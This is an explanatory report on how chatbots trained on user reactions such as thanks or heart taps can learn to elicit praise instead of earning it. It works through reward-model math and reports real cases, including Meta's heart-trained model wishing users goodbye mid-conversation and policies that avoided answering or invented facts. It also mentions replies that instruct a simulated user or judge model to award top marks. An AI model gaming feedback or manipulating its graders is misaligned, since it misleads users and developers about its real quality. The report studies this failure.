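# How a model trained on user reactions can learn to elicit praise instead of earning it

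## How does a user's reaction become a reward, and what is the failure?

Companies that run chatbots record users' reactions to replies, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a "thank you" in the next message. Some developers train their models on these reactions, so that a reply that drew a good reaction becomes more likely. This stops working when the model learns to get good reactions by some means other than giving good replies.

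Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why her bread comes out dense. The reply lists the usual causes (old yeast, short kneading, a cold kitchen) but not the actual one, her flour. It ends with "If this was useful, please reply with a thank you!" She types "thank you" because it takes no effort. A program that scans user messages for thanks records a success, and the next round of training makes the whole reply a little more likely, including the request for thanks.

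### From a reply to a number

A language model writes a reply one piece of text at a time, choosing each piece from a range of possibilities that each have a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen pieces gives the probability of the whole reply, so the model in effect assigns a probability to every reply it could give. Researchers who train models on user reactions call the model a policy and write it as π(y | x), the probability of reply y given the conversation x so far.

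In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, and each reply receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjustment does not depend on why a reply scored well.

When the score comes from users, a few steps lie between the reply and the number. The user sees the reply y and reacts in some way m, by typing a message, pressing a button or leaving. A detector D, which can be a list of keywords or another language model, then turns the reaction into a reward. If U(m | x, y) stands for how likely each reaction is after that reply, training pushes up the quantity

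$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; m \sim U(\cdot \mid x, y)}\,[\,D(m)\,]$$

which is the average reward over the replies the model gives and the reactions they meet. The quality of the reply has no term of its own here. It matters only through U, because good answers tend to draw thanks, and a line that asks for thanks enters through U as well.

Users react to few replies, but training requires a score for every reply, including those no user will ever see. Many developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on logged replies and reactions to predict how users would react to a new reply. They then use its predictions as the reward when training the policy, the model that writes the replies. If replies that asked for thanks were thanked more often in the logs, the reward model can learn to score replies higher for asking.

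Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. The bread example is feedback gaming, which is reward hacking that works by influencing whoever gives the feedback. Praise is earned when people give it because the reply was good, and elicited when something else in the reply brought it about. The trigger phrase is the wording that the detector counts as positive, here "thank you". A model can learn to elicit praise without having a plan or knowing that it is in training, as long as replies with the extra line score better on average.

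### The reactions that developers record

Buttons and emoji are the most deliberate signal, because people use them to give a verdict. Meta's researchers built a reward model from heart reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). But hardly anyone presses the button. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using Cider Chat, a coding assistant inside Google. Of roughly 36,000 turns, about 200 (0.6%) had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. By contrast, a language model rated the tone of the developers' messages as non-neutral in about 8% of turns.

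That ratio makes text an attractive source of feedback, though most of the extra feedback is complaints. About 7% of the turns were rated negative and only about 1% positive, so praise is nearly as scarce in text as button presses are. Nam and colleagues proposed using the tone rating to find instructive conversations and pick training data, but they did not use it as a reward.

Other work goes further and trains on the user's next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes learning from the feedback people give in their own words during ordinary conversations. Its experiments used a fixed set of logged conversations, but it predicts that a continuous loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its latest users, would bring major gains over this set-up. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents such a loop for personal agents, which learn from repeated questions, corrections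 and explicit feedback while in use. The difference between a fixed log and a live loop matters for feedback gaming because users in a live loop respond to each new habit the model develops, and their responses score it, whereas a fixed log contains no responses to those habits.

Later behaviour is another signal. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains an agent to rank higher the product that the customer went on to buy, and also extracts preferences from the customer's next message. Chatbot developers can look at whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the following week. These signals carry information that the user's words do not. At Google, developers whose messages were friendlier in one four-week period were somewhat more likely to use Cider Chat in the next, but the correlation was 0.15, which Nam and colleagues call low. A polite line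 may also be easier to elicit than a purchase or a return visit, which is one reason this report is mostly about thanks.

### How a message becomes a label

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label user messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. The signs of satisfaction include gratitude (the user thanks or compliments the agent), praise (words such as "excellent", or emoji) and positive closure (the user ends on a good note without asking for more). Signs of either kind appeared in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7%). In a small sample labelled by human annotators, praise and gratitude made up half of the signs of satisfaction, and a person can type either on request.

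In this scheme, language models wrote the preferred replies from scratch, based on a summary of what the user seemed to want, and training favoured those replies. A thank-you from the user did not raise the score of the reply that prompted it.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, tie the label more closely to the reply. A language model grades each follow-up message on five levels: rejection, correction, unclear, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. "Thanks, this solves it" is one of the prompt's examples for the top level. Praise was scarce here too. In a trial sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no explicit verdict, 17% were negative and 1% positive. After dropping most of the unclear cases, the researchers had about 186,000 replies with labels from 1 to 4, and on these they trained a reward model. Its score for a conversation and reply is

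$$R = 1 + P(\text{label} > 1) + P(\text{label} > 2) + P(\text{label} > 3)$$

which is the label the model expects the reply to get, on average.

The result suggests that user reactions carry information about quality. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer over one with a more appealing style, the larger version scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best conventional reward model in the comparison. On RewardBench, another standard test, it scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best competitor. But the replies in these tests did not come from a policy trained against this reward model, so the scores don't show how well it would judge replies from such a policy.

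The grading prompt allows the reply's quality to be considered only when the user's message is unclear. In that case, a good reply can move up a level and a bad one can drop to the bottom. A reply that receives thanks never gets this check. When one message counts as positive, a later step can also mark unclear messages as positive if they are on the same topic and within two turns. This step enlarged the positive set by 29%. Thanks that the model asked for could therefore make neighbouring replies count as positive too.

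The simplest detector is a word list. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses one to score the user's next message, giving up to +1 for words such as "thanks" or "continue" and −1 for words such as "incorrect" or "redo", and shrinking the score if the user has changed the subject. The score updates a stored profile of the user, a list of numbers that helps decide which remembered preferences go into the prompt. It does not change the language model's weights, so this system could not learn to ask for thanks through its reward. The choice of words can still have a large effect. When the researchers added noisy entries to the negative list, the long-term profiles roughly doubled in size and pointed in a largely different direction. All the tests used simulated users.

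### Three replies, two identical messages

A user could get one of three replies to the same question. The first is good, and the user writes "Thanks, this solves it." The second is mediocre and asks for thanks, and the user writes the same sentence. The third is good, and the user closes the window satisfied, without writing anything. The results below come from applying the published rules by hand.

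| Detector | Good answer, spontaneous thanks | Mediocre answer, thanks on request | Good answer, silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction criteria of Shi and colleagues | gratitude | gratitude | no message to label |
| Five-level scale of Peng and colleagues | top level | top level | no message to grade |
| Keywords of Hao and colleagues | positive | positive | no reward |
| Tone rating of Nam and colleagues | positive | positive | no score |

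A detector whose only input is the user's message gives the same score to earned thanks and requested thanks if the wording is identical. The tone rating at Google works this way. The keyword score also uses the user's previous message, to detect a change of subject, but it doesn't use the model's reply, which contains the request for thanks. Making such a detector better at recognising gratitude does not help, because both messages express gratitude and the difference is in what came before them.

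The other two detectors are less clear-cut. Their prompts contain the model's reply, including its request, but instruct the grader to disregard it. Peng and colleagues ask for a judgment "based solely on the user's latest message", and the instruction in *WildFeedback* is similar. A capable grader might still notice the request and score the thanks lower, but the rules don't tell it to. Under the criteria of Shi and colleagues, it might even count the user's doing what the model requested as a further sign of satisfaction, because the criteria include "compliance" (following the agent's suggestions or instructions).

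Checking the automatic labels against human judgment may not reveal the problem. In the Google study, the automatic label matched the human one in 75% of 150 sampled turns, but the annotators judged how satisfied the user seemed, not whether the answer was right, and their guidelines list "thanks!" as evidence of satisfaction.

In every row, a user who doesn't react produces no reward, even if the model answered well. A mediocre reply can earn the full reward by asking for a positive reaction.

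Users can thank a model that has failed, even when nobody asks for thanks. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on whichever of the day's attempts a detector had accepted. An early version of the detector, built on the labels of Peng and colleagues, classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with a confidence above 0.9. In a customer-service test, a later version interpreted the customers correctly, but 80% of the attempts the model learned from were still failures for which the customer had thanked it. The simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they did not know that the job was undone. Kongsilp kept the detector frozen and separate so that the model could not change how it was judged, but this does not stop a model from changing what users write, which is the only evidence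 the detector has.

### Asking, staging and instructing

In the bread example, the model asks the user for the trigger phrase, which is the plainest form of the failure. This differs from sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic reply changes the substance of the answer to win approval, which is usually sincere, if misinformed. But a model can ask for thanks after giving an accurate answer, and the user may thank it out of courtesy, even if they don't think the answer was good.

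Asking for feedback can also backfire, depending on the detector. *WildFeedback* counts "no engagement" as a sign of dissatisfaction, which includes users ignoring the agent's questions or requests for feedback, so a request that most people ignored would lose more reward than it gained. A keyword list doesn't detect ignored requests, so they don't lower the reward.

A model can also elicit praise without asking for it, by creating the situations in which people usually give it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A reward model trained on those presses can learn to score farewells highly. Users also often skipped the button after an early clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, which biased the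 reward model towards long answers and away from questions. A policy trained against such a reward model earns more reward by ending conversations early and warmly, or by answering at length when it should have asked a question. The developers judged these reward models too vulnerable to reward hacking for direct use in reinforcement learning, and used them only as an additional score when ranking candidate replies.

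Staging a moment that invites praise is closer to sycophancy than asking for praise is, and *CharacterFlywheel* links the bias towards endings to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. But a model can steer a conversation to a warm goodbye, when people give praise out of habit, without saying anything false or flattering.

The remaining form does not require a person. Developers often use a language model to play the user during training (a simulated user) or to grade the replies (a judge model). Because these models follow instructions, a reply can include an instruction for the simulated user to write the trigger phrase or for the judge model to award the top mark. Sycophancy towards a judge model would mean giving the kind of answer it tends to mark highly, whereas here the reply includes a direct instruction to give a high mark.

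No documented case has come to light of a model that learned, from rewards on user reactions, to ask people outright for the phrase that earned the reward. Some chatbots do ask for feedback, but they were designed to. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that asks the user for feedback when it estimates that it has made a mistake, and learns to predict the answer. Its question invites criticism when criticism is most likely, whereas a model that had learned to request praise would ask for it however good or bad its reply was.

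The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the behaviour would not arise, because few of these systems were set up in a way that could produce it. Hao and colleagues' profile updates leave the language model unchanged, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used fixed logs, and *CharacterFlywheel* kept its thumbs-up predictor out of direct reinforcement learning.

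## How could training teach a model to ask for praise?

A model can learn to ask for thanks by trial and error, as it learns any other behavior in reinforcement learning. Suppose the bread chatbot answers thousands of questions, and a few of its varied replies happen to end with a request for thanks. Users thank the chatbot more often after these replies than after the others. The next update makes such requests more likely, so the following batch of replies contains more of them, and the cycle repeats.

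### The update rule

The simplest version of the update is a method called REINFORCE, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out for language models. If θ stands for the model's weights and J for the average reward, the direction that increases J fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,]$$

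The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make reply y more likely. A training program samples a batch of replies, works out this change for each one, multiplies it by the reward R and moves the weights a small step along the average. Programs usually subtract a baseline from the reward first, such as the average reward for the same prompt, so that replies scoring above the baseline become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. The baseline reduces noise without altering the average direction.

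The same logic applies to any feature of a reply. Let f be 1 if the reply asks for thanks and 0 if it doesn't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, give the change in the feature's share after one small step of size η as

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\;\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

where the covariance is taken over different replies to the same prompt. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against a reward model of human preferences.) If replies that ask for thanks score higher than other replies to the same question, requests spread. Biologists use the same expression, part of the Price equation, for a trait that spreads because its carriers leave more offspring, and nobody supposes that the trait has a plan.

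Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rule by making altered copies of a reward model that put a higher or lower value on chosen features, including headers, list markers and a closing summary. Before training a policy, they used the covariance to predict how it would change. In the six copies they analysed, all 20 changes with a consistent forecast went in the predicted direction within 200 training steps, and the covariance explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length. They excluded two other copies, under a criterion set in advance, because many replies had grown to the length limit. The policy was small, at 1.7 billion parameters. The experiment did not test requests for thanks, but it did test closing summaries, which a model can also add to the end of almost any reply.

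### What a KL penalty does

Developers rarely let a policy pursue reward without restraint. Most subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model π₀, which they measure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours replies that used to be rare. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is the strength of the penalty.

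The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, no shift of probability between replies can help. Setting the derivative for each reply to zero, with a constant λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

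Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward / β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that control theorists reached the same form in the 2000s.

### An invented example with four kinds of reply

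Suppose a chatbot gives four kinds of reply to a question, and its reward is 1 if the user says thanks and 0 otherwise. The average reward for each kind of reply is then its chance of getting thanks. The numbers in the first two columns below are made up, and the last three columns follow from the formula.

| Reply | Starting share | Chance of thanks | Share at β = 0.2 | Share at β = 0.05 | Share at β = 0.02 |
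|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 90% | 0.10 | 90.2% | 58.6% | 0.4% |
| Good answer plus request | 1% | 0.30 | 2.7% | 35.5% | 98.9% |
| Poor answer plus request | 1% | 0.20 | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Poor answer | 8% | 0.02 | 5.4% | 1.1% | under 0.1% |

A request raises the chance of thanks for a good answer by 0.20, so training multiplies the odds of asking by exp(0.20 / β). This exponential causes the jump in the second row, because the factor is about 3 at β = 0.2, 55 at β = 0.05 and 22,000 at β = 0.02. Before training, the odds are 90 to 1 against asking, so most good answers include a request once β drops below about 0.044.

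Poor answers with a request also become more common at β = 0.05, rising from 1% to 4.8% of replies. In this example, a request adds 0.18 or 0.20 to the chance of thanks, more than the 0.08 or 0.10 that a better answer adds. At β = 0.02 their share falls again, because good answers with a request score even higher and displace the other kinds of reply.

At β = 0.05, training improves the model slightly, raising the share of good answers from 91% to 94%. But the rate of thanks rises from 9.7% to 17.5%, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model had improved much more. Thanks also become almost useless for telling good answers from poor ones. Before training, users thanked 10.2% of good answers and 4.0% of poor ones. Afterwards, the figures are 17.6% and 16.8%, because most of the remaining poor answers ask for thanks.

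These shares describe the end point of ideal training, which real runs don't reach. Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied β while raising the value of formatting. The policy's initial response was about the same at every β, and it then levelled off. Cutting β to a quarter slightly less than doubled the eventual change, whereas the theory predicts that it should quadruple. The example is therefore a better guide to which replies gain share than to how much they gain. Its values of β also don't carry over to other systems, since only the ratio of reward to β matters. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) reports a run with β = 0.2, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.005, but the two projects scaled their rewards separately.

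### Which reply gets the credit?

A training program has to determine which of the many replies in a conversation, and which words in those replies, led to a user's "thank you", a problem called credit assignment.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the standard set-up, in which the reward model scores only the finished reply and every piece of text before the last one receives a reward of zero. If a user thanks the model for a reply that explains yeast and asks for praise, training therefore credits both the explanation and the request. But the same explanation also appears in replies without the request, and those get fewer thanks, so over many samples the extra reward goes to the request.

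The training design determines which reply gets credit for a user's reaction. *OpenClaw-RL* uses each user message to score the reply just before it. A grading model votes +1, 0 or −1, and its published prompt lists a user who "says thanks" as an example of +1. A correction or a repeated request counts as −1, and an ambiguous message as 0. This design is well suited to reinforcing requests for thanks, because the user responds in the next message, and that message affects only the score of the reply that made the request.

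If a program instead gave one score to a conversation of ten replies, the reply that asked for praise would share the reward with the other nine, and training would need more data to single it out. But a system that rewards a reply based only on the next message gives no credit to one that leads to praise several turns later. It therefore favours asking for praise outright over slowly steering the conversation towards it.

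The prompt in *OpenClaw-RL* also gives +1 when the user simply moves on to the next task, so asking for praise gains nothing from users who would have done that anyway. It raises the score with users who would otherwise have written something ambiguous or nothing at all. A personal agent gives only one reply to each message, so the program has no alternative replies to compare it with and uses the score directly. It starts an update after collecting 16 samples. With such a small batch, the update reinforces a line that happened to appear in a few replies users gave thanks for, whether or not the line caused the thanks, and only later batches can correct the mistake.

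### When the reward model has learned a correlation

If rewards come straight from users, a request for praise has to get users to give it. A reward model can favor the request even if it doesn't influence users, as long as the phrase occurred alongside praise in the training data.

Suppose users often write "that fixed it" and then tap the heart on the chatbot's reply, "Glad that helped!" They were satisfied before the chatbot replied, but a reward model trained on these logs can still learn that replies containing "Glad that helped!" get hearts. When the policy later adds the phrase to a first attempt at an answer, the reward model scores that attempt higher, even though no user has reacted to it. Similarly, in Meta's data for *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, but this correlation doesn't mean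 that goodbyes please people.

Training directly on user reactions gives some protection against rewarding a phrase just because it appears in cheerful conversations. The covariance that drives learning is measured across replies to the same prompt, so a conversation's cheerfulness gives the phrase no advantage on average. A reward model can lose this protection because it learns from differences between conversations and then applies what it learned to compare replies within one conversation.

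Several groups have found reward models that respond to stock phrases. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to a model's replies, and a standard reward model lost far more accuracy than one built to ignore such cues. Preference data can already contain correlations between wording and preference. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected replies, and found that in mathematics a teacherly opening predicted preference better than correctness did.

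*UNMASK* did not test a reward model on these cues, so it shows only what a model could learn from such data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closer to testing cause and effect. It exaggerated one surface feature of a reply, for instance by adding redundant phrases, while keeping the rest of the content the same. It then compared which version preference models and people chose. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. A policy trained with such a model would earn reward for changes that most people don't prefer.

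### Over-optimisation

Training against a flawed reward model often helps at first, because high-scoring replies are better on average. As training continues, the policy produces more of the replies that the reward model scores too highly, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained weaker reward models on its verdicts, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold model. The weaker model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for fitted constants, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their curve for reinforcement learning as

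$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1), and further training beyond that point makes the replies worse. In the 2024 work, the same curve also fit methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

More recent experiments found a milder effect. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, then checked them with two stronger reward models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward did not show up in the stronger models' scores. In one run, that share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The stronger models' scores levelled off but barely fell, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

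Their policies learned whatever the particular reward model scored too highly. One reward model favoured displays of diligence, and policies trained against it often explained how to look up the answer to a plain factual question instead of giving it. They left 67% and 98% of the questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Another favoured confident detail, and its policies invented facts about nonexistent books and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, although they had already done so in 83% and 95% before this training. Sycophancy did not increase, and the reward models neither penalised nor rewarded replies that adopted a user's wrong suggestion. If that result holds more widely, a detector that overlooks requests for thanks will not teach a model to make them unless the requests raise the score, as they do if enough users comply.

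More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that M comparisons between replies can support when the policy may move a KL distance K from its start. Leaving out constants, it is

$$\text{gain} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, and the best gain they could reach closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. They tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled replies, not by training a policy.

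Except for the 2024 work, which used GPT-4's verdicts, these experiments treated a better reward model's score as "true" quality, so the flaw was the weaker model's imperfect imitation of that score. User reactions add a second flaw, because thanks are an imperfect measure of quality. More data can fix only the first. In the four-reply example, a reward model that predicted thanks perfectly would still give a good answer 0.10 and the same answer with a request for praise 0.30, so training against it would teach the policy to ask.

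### When a model would not learn to ask

The simplest obstacle is that the policy never produces a request for praise. Under the KL formula, a reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give hardly any text a probability of exactly zero, but training can only reinforce replies that are sampled. Wang, Du and colleagues sampled 512 replies per step for 600 steps. If one reply in a million asked for thanks, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing any such reply in the whole run. If one in a hundred did, about five would appear in every step. A chatbot that already ends its answers with "Was this helpful?" is therefore much more likely to learn the habit than one that never mentions feedback.

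The users' response matters too, and so does the detector's treatment of it. Let p be the chance of thanks and q the chance of a complaint, which scores −1, and let w be the weight that the detector gives to thanks that follow a request. Asking pays if

$$w\,p_{\text{ask}} - q_{\text{ask}} \;>\; p_{\text{no ask}} - q_{\text{no ask}}$$

In the example, a request after a good answer raises thanks by 20 percentage points. With full weight (w = 1), the request no longer raises the average score if it also raises complaints by 20 points. Annoyance that users don't express doesn't lower the score, since silence scores zero.

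A detector can also discount thanks that the model requested. If there are no complaints, asking no longer raises the reward for a good answer once w falls to one third, because 0.30 × 1/3 equals the 0.10 that a good answer gets unprompted. At that weight, asking still raises the reward for a poor answer from 0.02 to 0.067, so the model would learn to ask only after poor answers. To remove the incentive in both cases, w has to fall to 0.1.

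A strong KL penalty keeps requests for praise rare, but they still raise the reward. At β = 0.2, one round of training increases them from 2% of replies to a little over 4%. If the developer then starts the next round from the new model, the penalty no longer penalizes the requests it has already learned, and the exponential factors multiply. If each round reaches its optimum and users keep reacting in the same way, four rounds at β = 0.2 produce the same shares as one round at β = 0.05, with requests in 40% of replies.

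## What happened when models were trained on real users' reactions?

When developers trained chatbots on real users' reactions, the chatbots learned habits that drew good reactions but didn't improve their answers. The published accounts describe chatbots saying goodbye, flattering users and avoiding work, but none describes a chatbot asking outright for thanks. The earliest experiments predate ChatGPT by a few years.

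In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put small chatbots on a website and logged 14,232 exchanges with visitors. They scored each reply by what the visitor wrote next, with points for positive sentiment, for laughter (the number of "ha"s) and for longer messages and conversations. They also gave points for asking questions, which a bot could earn however the visitor reacted. New bots trained on this log without a KL penalty asked a question in every turn, often in sentences that made no sense. Bots trained with the penalty wrote normal sentences and became cheerful, polite and supportive.

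A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used about three times as much data. It includes a conversation in which a user writes "hey, what's up?" and the bot wishes them a great day and all the best. The user thanks the bot and calls it sweet. This is a small case of elicited praise, because the bot had not helped with anything, though it did not ask for the praise either.

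The bot that drew the warmest reactions scored 0.25 standard deviations above average on a combined measure of user reactions, while the bot without reinforcement learning scored 0.04 below average. But when people who chatted with the bots rated them on five seven-point scales, the first bot's ratings totaled 11.3 and the second's 16.0. Good wishes probably don't fully explain the first bot's low ratings. The trained bots also repeated themselves a lot, which the researchers attributed to the small amount of data. In 2019, the team had trained eight bots on a single reward each, and the one rewarded for users' positive sentiment got the best quality ratings, so the reactions did carry some information about quality.

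### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and mark it with a heart. They do this for about one reply in a thousand, most often in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end a conversation warmly. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, selected so that 10% had a heart. The model estimated the chance that the latest reply would get a heart, based on up to ten turns of conversation.

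The reward model predicted hearts well. The researchers used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to get hearts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave those versions hearts. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone or style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely give refusals a heart.

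The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments scored each. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and the team trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Training ran for about 10,000 steps.

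Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so on the prompts for hearts, only the predicted chance of a heart determined which of the four replies won. A needless goodbye carried no penalty there for being unhelpful, although training on the helpfulness prompts could still discourage the habit in general.

For the live test, Meta assigned users to the three versions at random and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

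| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%) and by 28% in the aggressive one (about 19% to 37%). The smaller rise is uncertain, and its interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and give many hearts.

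The researchers saw clear reward hacking only in the aggressive version, which said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. But the versions differed only in degree. Use of "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate version too, and the researchers' examples from comparing that version with the baseline include a high-scoring reply that answers a user's greeting by saying how nice the chat was and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained for hearts also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question such as "How can I help you further?"

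These habits reflect when people give hearts. People often give one to the chatbot's goodbye at the end of a conversation, which fits the doubled rate of hearts on messages with "bye". A reward model that has learned this correlation can also favour a goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

The drop in follow-up questions may have made requests for praise less likely, because a habit of closing questions is one route to them.

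### Where did the extra hearts come from?

The goodbyes are the most striking change, but they can't account for much of the rise in hearts. In the aggressive version, the share of replies containing "bye" grew by about 2.1 percentage points. If each of these replies was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart, the relative gain was

$$(0.028 - 0.0072)\times(2-1) \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 of the 28 points. To explain all 28, a reply with "bye" would have to be more than 14 times as likely to get a heart as other replies. Even the factor of two may be too generous, since it comes mostly from conversations that were ending anyway, and a goodbye to someone who has just said hello probably pleases fewer people.

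The count misses farewells that don't contain the word, such as "take care". These could contribute to the effect, but if they also doubled the chance of a heart, about 28 more replies in every hundred would have to be farewells to produce all of it.

Tone is the more likely explanation for most of the rise in hearts. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier confirmed the shift. Their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth matters more than in a tax question. This evidence is indirect, because Meta did not test a version with the new tone but without the goodbyes.

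If most of the extra hearts came from the model's tone, it is harder to say how many of them it earned, because a person who wants company may rightly prefer a warmer reply. In one example, a user says their day is going badly, and both versions of the model offer to listen. The version trained for hearts drops the final "What's on your mind?" and adds reassurance and a list of places to get help. Some people would find that better, and others would feel brushed off.

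The helpfulness scores suggest that something got worse. The researchers give the drops as 4% and 16%, but a percentage is hard to interpret here, because the scale has no natural zero. The reward model learned from pairs of replies by the Bradley-Terry method, in which the chance that annotators prefer reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores s:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

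If the published averages are on that scale, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply about 56% of the time. Against the moderate version, they would prefer it about 52% of the time. These losses are modest, and they are another model's estimates, since annotators did not compare the three versions directly.

Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. People whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. But the live test raised the share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds by only about 0.02%, which is too small to matter. The correlation therefore does not show that the aggressive version was better for its users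 over time, and the researchers name retention as a topic for future work.

This failure also differs from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, where a policy exploits the mistakes of an imperfect reward model. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, while the live increases in hearts were 9.7% and 28%. The comparison is rough because the reward model's training data had far more hearts than real traffic, but most of the predicted gain seems to have been real. The failure came from treating hearts as a measure of quality.

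### A second Meta team and its failed version

*CharacterFlywheel* covers a different Meta product, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers built 15 versions and tested each of the last eight on live users for a week. Their goal was engagement itself, which they measured by breadth (how regularly people engaged over the week) and depth (how much people engaged, among those who engaged at all).

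Seven of the eight versions did better than the one before on both breadth and depth. The exception was version 12, where breadth stayed flat (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The version before it had raised depth by 18.2%.

The reward models had given conflicting results for version 12 before the engagement figures came in. One, trained on conversations with real users, scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, whereas successful versions usually won 50% to 65%. Another, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, scored them higher in only 43.7%. The developers concluded that training had led the policy to produce replies that the first reward model scored too highly. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did well, but one failure is little evidence for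 exactly where the limit should be.

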